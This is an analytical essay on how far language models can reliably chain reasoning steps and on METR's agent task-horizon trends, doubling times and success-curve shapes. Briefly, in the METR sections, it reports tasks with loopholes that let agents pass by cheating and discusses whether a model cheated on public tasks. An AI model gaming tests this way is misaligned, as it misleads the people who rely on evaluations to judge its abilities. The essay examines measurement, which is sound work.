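The range of 19 to 31 does not describe the best models of late 2026, because every model in the study dates from 2024 or 2025. OpenAI's reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so their values are lower limits. Guo and colleagues capped the visible output at 8,192 tokens and did not record how often the cap cut an answer short. With access to a program that solves the puzzles, the same models succeeded on 76–94% of those deeper than 20, compared with 17–42% without it.

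### Proofs in Prolog

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests more recent models on generated logic problems that are much closer to the Orla example. The problems are written in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Under a typical rule, p holds between X and Y if q holds between Y and X and s holds of X. The model has to say whether a given statement can be proved. Only one rule leads to each kind of conclusion, so the model never has to choose between routes or back out of a dead end. But it has to keep track of each object's position, because rules can reverse the order of the names.

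The test contains 200 problems at each even-numbered depth from 0 to 22, half of them provable. To make an unprovable problem, the generator changes one fact that the proof needs. Since random guessing scores 50%, a score of 75% corresponds to solving half the problems and guessing the rest.

All eight models scored close to 100% on the shallowest problems, and most were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best. Its accuracy stayed high up to depth 16 and then fell to 67% at depth 20, the score a model would get by solving about a third of the problems and guessing the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. By the 75% criterion, GPT-5.5's reliable depth is therefore between 16 and 20, and Claude Opus 4.7's is probably in the low to mid teens.

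As depth grew, most of the failing models answered "unprovable" more and more often rather than guessing at random. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the others, for an accuracy of about 47%, slightly worse than answering "unprovable" every time. Correct answers could also rest on bad reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements at this depth, but it identified the missing fact in its reasoning summaries in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others, it named a different fact that was in fact provable. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort these explanations and checked a tenth of them by hand, so the counts are approximate.

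Deeper problems are also much longer. The median length rises from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, because most rules have more than one condition and each condition needs its own proof. To separate the effect of depth from that of length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote 50 programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked questions of different depths about each one. The table shows the average accuracy of four open-weight models on the original problems and on these 50 programs.

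| Depth | Original problems | Median length (tokens) | Fixed programs of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

Answering a depth-0 question only requires checking whether a fact is in the program, and the longer text alone lowered scores on these questions by nearly 14 points. With the text held constant, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered scores by a further 17 points, so length and depth had about the same effect. This comparison still doesn't separate depth from the amount of work, because a deeper question about the same program usually requires using more of its rules.

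The output limit may also have hurt the models on the largest problems. Most could write up to 64,000 tokens, barely more than the length of a depth-22 program, so a model that wrote out the whole proof once would have almost no room left. But only the older Qwen3.5 models kept writing longer chains of thought as the problems got deeper, and they failed mainly because they ran out of tokens before answering. The other models' chains of thought stopped getting longer, and they gave an answer instead of reasoning further, so a higher limit might not have helped them much.

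### Checking the steps and shortening the question

Checking the whole proof with a program reduces the problem of right answers reached through faulty reasoning. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write, check and repair proofs in very simple formal notation. Their checker overlooks small notation errors and finds the first real mistake in the logic. The problems and their solutions fit in a few pages, so context and output limits can't explain the failures. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, scores ranged from 35% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and the smaller o4-mini scored 6%.

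Many failed proofs followed a sound strategy and went wrong in the details. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often used an invalid inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when they saw it by itself. This supports Sinha and colleagues' emphasis on execution. If models are less accurate on a step inside a long proof than on the same step in isolation, researchers who measure p on single steps and apply the p^n formula will predict longer chains than the models can manage.

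*LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reduces the amount of reading further. Its 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic have short questions with checkable answers, but solving one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The designers chose problems in which leading models could handle each step separately. At release, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 9.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 6.1%. Long input cannot explain these failures, although a long chain of thought also fills the context.

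OpenAI and Google have replaced these models, so the scores are a baseline and don't show what models can do in late 2026. They also don't give a reliable estimate of how many steps a model can chain. If every problem were a plain chain, a score of 9.8% would imply an accuracy per step of about 97.7% for chains of 100 steps and about 99.8% for chains of 1,000. The real problems are networks of connected steps in which a model must also plan its route, and an average over all of them doesn't show the depth at which accuracy falls below a given threshold.

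### Why the results differ a hundredfold

GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, while GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company, began to fail on proofs less than 20 steps deep. GPT-5's result also uses a stricter accuracy threshold. At 50% accuracy, GPT-5 would reach about 6,800 additions if its error rate stayed constant.

Most of this gap probably reflects the difference between depth and total work. In the Prolog problems, the proof needs every rule and fact in the program. If each takes ten to twenty tokens, a depth-22 problem of 62,000 tokens has roughly 3,000 to 6,000 rules and facts. A depth-16 problem, which GPT-5.5 still handled well, has around a thousand. By these rough estimates, GPT-5.5's result on proofs is much closer to GPT-5's result on sums when counted by operations instead of depth. A proof of modest depth can therefore be very large, and the same caution applies to ScaleLogic.

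The steps are also unequal. An addition changes one number, and a mistake in it doesn't affect which numbers the model has to add next. A swap in a permutation puzzle requires the model to keep up to 16 numbers in their places, and one misplaced number usually ruins every arrangement that follows. DeepSeek-R1 added more than 100 numbers at the 80% threshold, equivalent to more than 300 at 50% if its error rate were constant, but its limit on the puzzles was a depth of 29. The difference is tenfold, although Guo and colleagues used a version of the model from May 2025 and Sinha and colleagues may have used another.

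The kind of step can't explain everything. Under the same test conditions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 24 on all five of Guo and colleagues' synthetic tasks, including a chain of arithmetic. The rules of the test also matter, above all whether a model may reason before it answers. That alone explains why DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions while DeepSeek-R1 succeeded at more than 100, and it helps explain why Qwen3-32B went wrong within 15 turns on sums that reasoning models could continue for hundreds of turns.

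A reliable depth is therefore meaningful only with the test, the threshold and the conditions under which the model worked. Most of the apparent hundredfold improvement in nine months, from GPT-4o's 22 swaps to GPT-5's 2,176 additions, comes from the change of test.

### Is reliable depth doubling?

Estimating a doubling time requires giving successive models the same test. The permutation puzzles come closest to meeting this requirement, because Guo and colleagues identified the exact, dated versions of eight models they used.

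| Model | Version from | Depth at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | January 2025 | 28 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 31 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 27 |

The best reliable depth in the table dates from January 2025, and nothing exceeded it in the following ten months. Kwa and colleagues first estimated that task horizons double every seven months, and at that rate they would have grown almost fourfold over the whole period. Taken at face value, the table shows that task horizons grew while reliable depth stayed the same.

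The main difference in the table is between the models that Guo and colleagues class as specialised for reasoning, which score 28 to 31, and the general-purpose models, which score 22 to 27. Both of the latest models are general-purpose, so the table gives little evidence of how far the best reasoning models had come by then. Within the general-purpose group, the newer models do better than the older ones, but only by a few steps. Some of the values also look odd. Llama 3.3 70B reportedly reached 50% at depth 28, well beyond GPT-4o's 22, yet it solved only 25% of the puzzles deeper than 20, compared with GPT-4o's 28%. Both pairs of figures can be right only if Llama's accuracy falls very quickly after depth 28.

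The running-sum results point in the opposite direction and are no more useful. Between Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the best length in a single turn rose from 432 to 2,176, which would mean a doubling time of about five weeks. But this compares two companies' models at two moments, and Grok 4, which came out between them, did worse than either. The Prolog test covers only models from 2026. Even taken together, these experiments don't establish a doubling time for reliable depth or show whether it has been growing exponentially.

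The closest result to a trend measures length in human time instead of steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how long a question can take a person before models that answer without any chain of thought get it right only half the time. It fitted the same kind of logistic curve as Kwa and colleagues and found that this limit doubles every 373 days. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at 167 to 691 days, and includes the seven-month doubling time of task horizons. The result covers what a model can work out without writing out its reasoning, whereas most of the gains in the running-sum test came from written reasoning.

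Even this series is becoming harder to extend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in a suite of such questions, up from 4 for GPT-5.5. A logistic curve becomes unreliable when a model gets almost everything right. Problem generators can avoid this by producing deeper problems as models improve, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues have published their generator. Running it on models from several years, with equal limits on reasoning, would provide the missing series.

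## The record of AI agents' task horizons

METR has used one method to measure the task horizons of models released from 2019 onwards, so it can fit a trend to the results. There is no comparable continuous record for reliable depth.

### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of about 3.3 a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that growth may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024.

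METR also tried fitting other curves to the data for models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. METR decided against a curve that levels off because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so tiny changes in the measurements would have moved the predicted ceiling enormously.

In January 2026, METR released a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and changed the instructions or human completion times of another 53. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

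The table compares the doubling times on the two suites, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | First suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the 197-day doubling time uses their old values, and the new tasks made almost no difference over the whole period. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

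METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this had little effect on the estimates. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR concluded that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so produce a slightly different trend. A doubling time therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks, even when the models are the same.

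The figures since 2024 are the least certain in the table. They are based on few models and a short period, and METR gave no uncertainty intervals for them.

### From an afternoon to a working week

Over the next few months, the record came close to the limit of the new suite. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably.

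METR originally published a value of 14.5 hours for this model. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR says the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running page of results, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. To estimate a 50% horizon, researchers need tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the agent fails, and the suite had few of those left. The page also listed several recent models without a horizon estimate, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two that did best on Al-Negheimish and colleagues' Prolog proofs.

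Kinniment and colleagues updated the record with their longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse on the update's few judgment tasks, which have no automatic check.

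The new growth rate is consistent with the older values. Forty hours is about 11 times GPT-5's horizon on Time Horizon 1.1, or three and a half doublings. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, 15 months before the update, so each doubling took at most about four and a half months. This comparison is rough because the two values come from different suites. A forty-hour horizon also puts the best agents of November 2026 at the top of Cotra's range.

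| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min (58 min–2 h 50 min) | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) | – |
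| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5.3–66 h) | about 1 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week | – |

The 50% values up to Opus 4.6 are from Time Horizon 1.1. The 80% values for the three 2025 models are from the first suite; tdo (2025) recorded them in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published its GPT-5 results.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample from its own task families, tasks and runs, and fits the curve again. The interval shows how much the estimated horizon varies with the selection of tasks. On the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR insisted that readers take those limits seriously.

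The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the upper limit for the next model, Opus 4.6, was 5.5 times the estimate. METR has to keep adding long tasks to maintain the same precision, and each one costs more to build and to time.

The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can determine a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and excluding those tasks barely changes most models' results. But METR found that excluding them reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, mainly because the model scored highly on the public machine-learning research tasks. METR saw no sign that it had cheated on them. Both estimates of its horizon are valid, about seven hours without the public tasks and about 12 with them.

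The 80% horizons are even less certain. On the first suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, while for Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 12. If these ratios are accurate, 50% horizons have recently grown much faster than 80% horizons. That would contradict the compounding theory, in which the two rise together, and would end the close match between their doubling times that Ord pointed out.

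However, the few failures on easy tasks that flatten METR's curve may account for the whole difference. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be about eight hours and its 80% horizon about two hours. The ratio would be four, at the bottom of the range that Kwa and colleagues first measured.

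*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* moves the 80% horizons in the opposite direction, estimating that they are roughly ten times too long. This is because METR's statistical model describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, while at a high success rate harder tasks lower the horizon more than easier ones raise it. Defensible estimates of the same AI model's 80% horizon could therefore differ by a factor of about 20. This complicates comparisons with reasoning depth, since Sinha and colleagues measured their running sums at the 80% threshold. However, the tenfold correction would apply equally to all AI models, so it would shorten their horizons without much changing the growth rate.

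### Guessed human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when no one has been timed completing it. Among tasks of eight hours or more, the share with a timed human completion fell from 6 of 14 in the first suite to 5 of 31 in Time Horizon 1.1. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November 2026 update are also estimates.

In an analysis from late November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through METR's whole calculation, allowing for tasks that few people had attempted, failed attempts, and tasks whose length is only a guess. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, which is modest compared with the uncertainty already caused by the small number of tasks.

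A systematic error would be worse. The experts METR hired might all be faster or slower than typical experts. If they differed from typical experts by as much as individual experts usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's true horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28, rather than 12.

An error of this kind has little effect on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. The error changes all horizons by the same factor, so the ratio between an early model's horizon and a late one's stays the same.

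The trend would change if the error grew with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished faster than typical experts. METR would then have underestimated both the length of the long tasks and the recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

Even this error would need to be large to change the doubling time much. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 91-fold, or six and a half doublings. If the longest tasks were twice as long as METR believes, the horizon would have doubled once more in the same period, and the doubling time would be only about 13% shorter.

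### Other kinds of work

In a 2025 study, METR applied task horizons beyond software and research, to tasks including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It had to adapt its method to coarser data, and the data for many of these benchmarks are weaker than its own. METR reports similar exponential growth across these domains, from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

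These differences rule out a single conversion between steps and hours. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon in software and a reliable depth of 60 steps, or one error-prone step every two minutes. METR's estimate for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times lower than for software, so the same agent's horizon there would be about one to three minutes. If its reliable depth were still 60 steps, each minute of computer use would have to contain 20 to 50 steps. Computer use may in fact involve more steps per minute, since people click and type quickly. But the agent may also read a screen much less accurately than it reads code, in which case the conversion factor would partly reflect a difference in step accuracy.

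If time horizons in two domains differ by a constant factor, their doubling times are still equal, so growth rates are a better basis for comparison than levels. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, doubts that similar growth across benchmarks independently confirms the trend, because many of the human times on the other benchmarks are also guesses, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of these benchmarks. The last objection is the most serious for the trend, because training for benchmarks could speed up growth on all of them at once without speeding up growth on ordinary work.

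Internal data from AI companies give some support to this worry. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task horizons on this work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

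Naam compares against extrapolations that predict METR's results from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 80% horizon is the value most sensitive to the choice of method. Some staff requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. The difference in level is unsurprising given METR's study across domains. The slower growth would matter more if it continued, but four months at one company is too short a period to establish a separate trend.

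### The growth rate that reasoning depth would have to match

The acceleration since 2023 is hard to explain as an effect of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a steadily improving model should move through that range quickly. The best models crossed it between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at one hour. Horizons doubled about every 170 days in that period, and about every 110 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, beyond the 30-minute mark. The scale should have made growth slower in the second period, although two pairs of models are thin evidence.

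If a minute of human work always contained the same number of error-prone steps, reliable depth would have to double as fast as the horizon. The horizon grows nearly sevenfold a year if it doubles every 131 days, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose the best model at the end of 2024 could chain 20 steps at a 50% success rate. To keep that success rate, the best model would have to chain about 140 steps by the end of 2025, after a year at the slower rate, and about 1,400 by the end of 2026, after a year at the faster one. The error rate per step would have to fall from 3.4% to 0.5% and then to 0.05%. On Guo and colleagues' permutation puzzles, no model released by November 2025 exceeded 31 steps.

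If a task ten times as long has only five times as many error-prone steps, depth would need to double only about every five months to match a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Depth would then grow fivefold a year. Confirming this would require measuring that growth in models from the same years, using the same test and threshold throughout.

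## What the shape of the success curves shows about failure

If every minute of human work contained the same number of equally risky steps, an agent's success rate would fall along one particular curve as tasks got longer. METR has published its agents' passes and failures, so outsiders can check whether the success rate follows that curve.

### Half-lives for agents

Ord made the first attempt in May 2025, fitting exponential curves, which a constant hazard rate produces, to METR's success rates for six agents. They fitted better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others, but about equally well overall, even though the exponential has one adjustable parameter per agent and the logistic has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is about 4, whereas a constant hazard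 rate implies 3.1. Ord attributed the difference to noise.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence of how agents fail. One would expect a constant hazard if a task were a long series of subtasks, any of which could make the whole task fail, and if agents seldom recovered from mistakes. A constant hazard would also mean that an agent an hour into a task is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started, which Ord found surprising for something that reasons. He did not formally test the fit, and he asked for such a test.

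Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. However, the human curve pools people of different ability, while each agent's curve describes a single agent, and Ord pointed out that pooling alone would slow the decline.

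### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) ran a more formal comparison in January, using the Weibull curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It adds one parameter to Ord's curve, the shape κ:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

Here h is the 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. (Hamilton uses a scale parameter λ instead of h, which gives the same family of curves.) The hazard rate at minute t is proportional to t^(κ−1). It is constant if κ is 1, which gives Ord's half-life. It rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1.

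| Shape κ | Change in hazard when t doubles | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Success on a task eight times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | −7% | 3.5 | 1% |
| 0.6 | −24% | 6.6 | 9% |
| 0.37 | −35% | 21 | 22% |

The fitted shape parameter was below 1 for every agent and for people, whose value was about 0.37. Hamilton puts the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, whereas Ord, discussing the same fits, says the models cluster around 0.6. The difference matters because the half-life account is nearly right at 0.9 but well off at 0.6.

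Hamilton found no correlation between a model's size and its κ. Larger and newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but their rates fell over the course of a task in much the same way as those of smaller and older models.

These results led Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but every model's κ was significantly below 1. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents all attempted tasks from the same suite, and anything in the suite that flattens one agent's curve will tend to flatten the others.

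Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's logistic for seven others, while a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves barely differ at success rates between 20% and 80%, but they diverge at the extremes. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's.

### GPT-5 as an example

Two horizons are enough to work out κ. On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 3.1^(1/κ), so κ = ln(3.1) / ln(ratio). *tdko's Shortform* gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 137 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25, for a ratio of 5.5 and a κ of about 0.67. In a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 26 minutes, which makes κ about 0.68.

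The ratio between one model's 80% and 50% horizons is weak evidence about whether its hazard is constant. A constant hazard would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well within the 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. Both horizons also come from one logistic curve, so their ratio depends only on how steep that curve is.

Errors in the human times make the curve less steep. If METR has underestimated how long some tasks take, agents will fail tasks that look short, which lowers the 80% horizon. In its March 2026 note, METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. With this correction, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to 76. The ratio between them fell from about 10 to 6, and the implied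 κ rose from 0.49 to 0.63. METR warned readers not to rely on these values because the method extrapolates beyond the data.

The same note suggests that differences in shape between models are mostly noise. METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it from the rest. The predictions were best when all models shared one slope. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit Ord's expectations. It had an excellent 50% horizon and an average 80% one, so he expected a κ close to the human value, but the fit gave one much like the other models'. With a shared slope and the correction for noisy human times, Opus 4.6's ratio is 5.2. On these estimates, measurement error explains part of the gap between the models' ratios and 3.1, but a good deal remains.

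### Safer with time, or simply an easier task?

Hamilton interprets this to mean that models get better as a task goes on instead of accumulating errors. If so, repair is a natural explanation, since a long task is less risky for an agent that can undo its mistakes. But METR's data don't record when a run failed. Each entry gives the human time for a whole task and whether the agent passed. The "hazard at minute 60" therefore comes from comparing tasks of about an hour with shorter tasks, not from observing agents become less likely to fail during a run. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in these data.

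A mixture of easy and hard tasks can raise the ratio of the two horizons. It can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have one of 1.0 per hour.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard per hour |
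|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 61% | 78% | 0.45 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |

The apparent hazard falls by more than three quarters, although the hazard doesn't fall for either kind of task. The 80% horizon is 26 minutes and the 50% horizon is 108 minutes, a ratio of 4.1. Fitting a Weibull curve to those two points gives a κ of 0.81, well within Hamilton's range for leading models.

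METR reported that, in repeated runs on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model passed every run on about a third of the tasks and failed every run on another third. Repair alone cannot explain this split. It would lengthen the horizon, but if all tasks of a given length were equally hard, each run near that horizon would still be close to a coin toss. Tasks of similar length must therefore also differ in difficulty.

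With the example's tenfold difference in hazard, the imaginary agent at its 50% horizon would pass all six runs on only about 17% of tasks and fail all six on another 17%. For each share to reach a third, the hazards of the two equal groups would have to differ about fortyfold. The 50% horizon would then be 5.6 times the 80% horizon, almost exactly GPT-5's ratio, without any repair. Two groups are still too crude to describe the whole curve, because they would give GPT-5 a 39% chance of success on an eight-hour task, against 26% on METR's logistic. A wider spread of difficulties removes the discrepancy, and Zhao's proof guarantees that some mixture will reproduce the logistic exactly, because GPT-5's ratio is above four.

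Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across 26 AI models when they looked at each model's set of repeated runs on each task. If runs were independent and METR's curve with a shared slope gave the correct success probabilities, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets. They actually did so in 83%.

An agent may be unable to complete a task for reasons unrelated to how many steps it takes. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed abilities the agent did not have. Removing seven problematic tasks raised the horizons of that model and GPT-5 by about 28%. METR also considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR cautions that picking the luckiest agent on every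 task inflates this figure, but some of the difference is probably because agents fail different tasks.

If difficulty varies this much, an agent can lengthen its horizon by learning to do tasks it used to fail every time, with no change in its error rate on the others. That weakens the argument from step accuracy. Depth could still matter, because two tasks that each take a person two hours could require chains of reasoning of very different lengths. A model would then pass one consistently and fail the other, and the time a person takes would poorly predict which one it passes.

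### Human time as a difficulty rating

Ord's account treats a long task as one with more places to fail. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, starts from the fact that a long task is also more likely to contain one very hard part. In his model, success depends only on the hardest part.

Imagine that the task draws n random numbers and the AI model draws m from the same distribution. The model succeeds if the largest number of all is one of its own. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is m / (n + m). If n is proportional to the human time t, this becomes

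p = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is METR's logistic curve with its slope β fixed at 1. The same rule describes games between two players in the Bradley–Terry system, a relative of chess ratings. Human time becomes the task's rating, and the horizon becomes the agent's.

The predictions differ slightly from those of a half-life. When a task is twice as long as the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is a third, compared with a quarter under a half-life. The 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than the half-life's ratio of 3.1. When Hilton ran METR's own code, the slopes for AI models ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most were a little below 1, which noise in the human times would explain. The slope for people was 0.56.

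Hilton does not claim that the model is complete. It leaves out failures on parts easier than the hardest one, just as a constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that it would be more natural for an agent to face a series of challenges of varying difficulty, and described the constant-hazard model as a null hypothesis that he expected another model to outperform eventually.

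The shape of the curve cannot settle the disagreement, because constant hazards give an average success rate of exactly 1 / (1 + t/h) if they vary across tasks in a particular way, with many low ones and exponentially fewer high ones. Repeated runs are more informative, but they don't fit Hilton's model neatly either. If a task's numbers were drawn once and kept, while the agent's were drawn afresh on each run, an agent at its 50% horizon would pass all six runs on one task in seven. That is less than half the share METR reported for GPT-5, so some of the agent's strengths and weaknesses must also persist from run to run.

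The two accounts differ on what a longer horizon would mean. Under a constant hazard, an agent doubles its horizon by halving its error rate, which should also double its reliable depth. Under Hilton's model, it doubles its horizon by overcoming harder obstacles. Those obstacles might be long deductions, but they might equally be an unfamiliar programming library or a misleading error message, in which case there would be no reason to expect reliable depth to grow at the same rate.

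### A stretch where length hardly matters

METR's logistic and Hilton's version both assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, however long the task. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in an October 2026 study. They estimated the difficulty of each of 228 tasks from which AI models had passed it, and also used human time and results on related tasks. They then used a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, to describe how difficulty rises with human time. Their statistical model also accounted for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

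This spline produces the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. To test it, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on families of tasks they had left out of the fit. The spline did better than the best of METR's logistic versions on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation.

The success curve could not have a flat stretch if tasks contained a constant number of error-prone steps per minute. A 30-minute task would contain 15 times as many such steps as a 2-minute task, so an agent that passed 90% of the 2-minute tasks would pass 0.9^15, or about 21%, of the 30-minute ones. In METR's data, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult. Either the extra 28 minutes contain very few steps at which an agent can fail, or the steps in the longer tasks are much easier.

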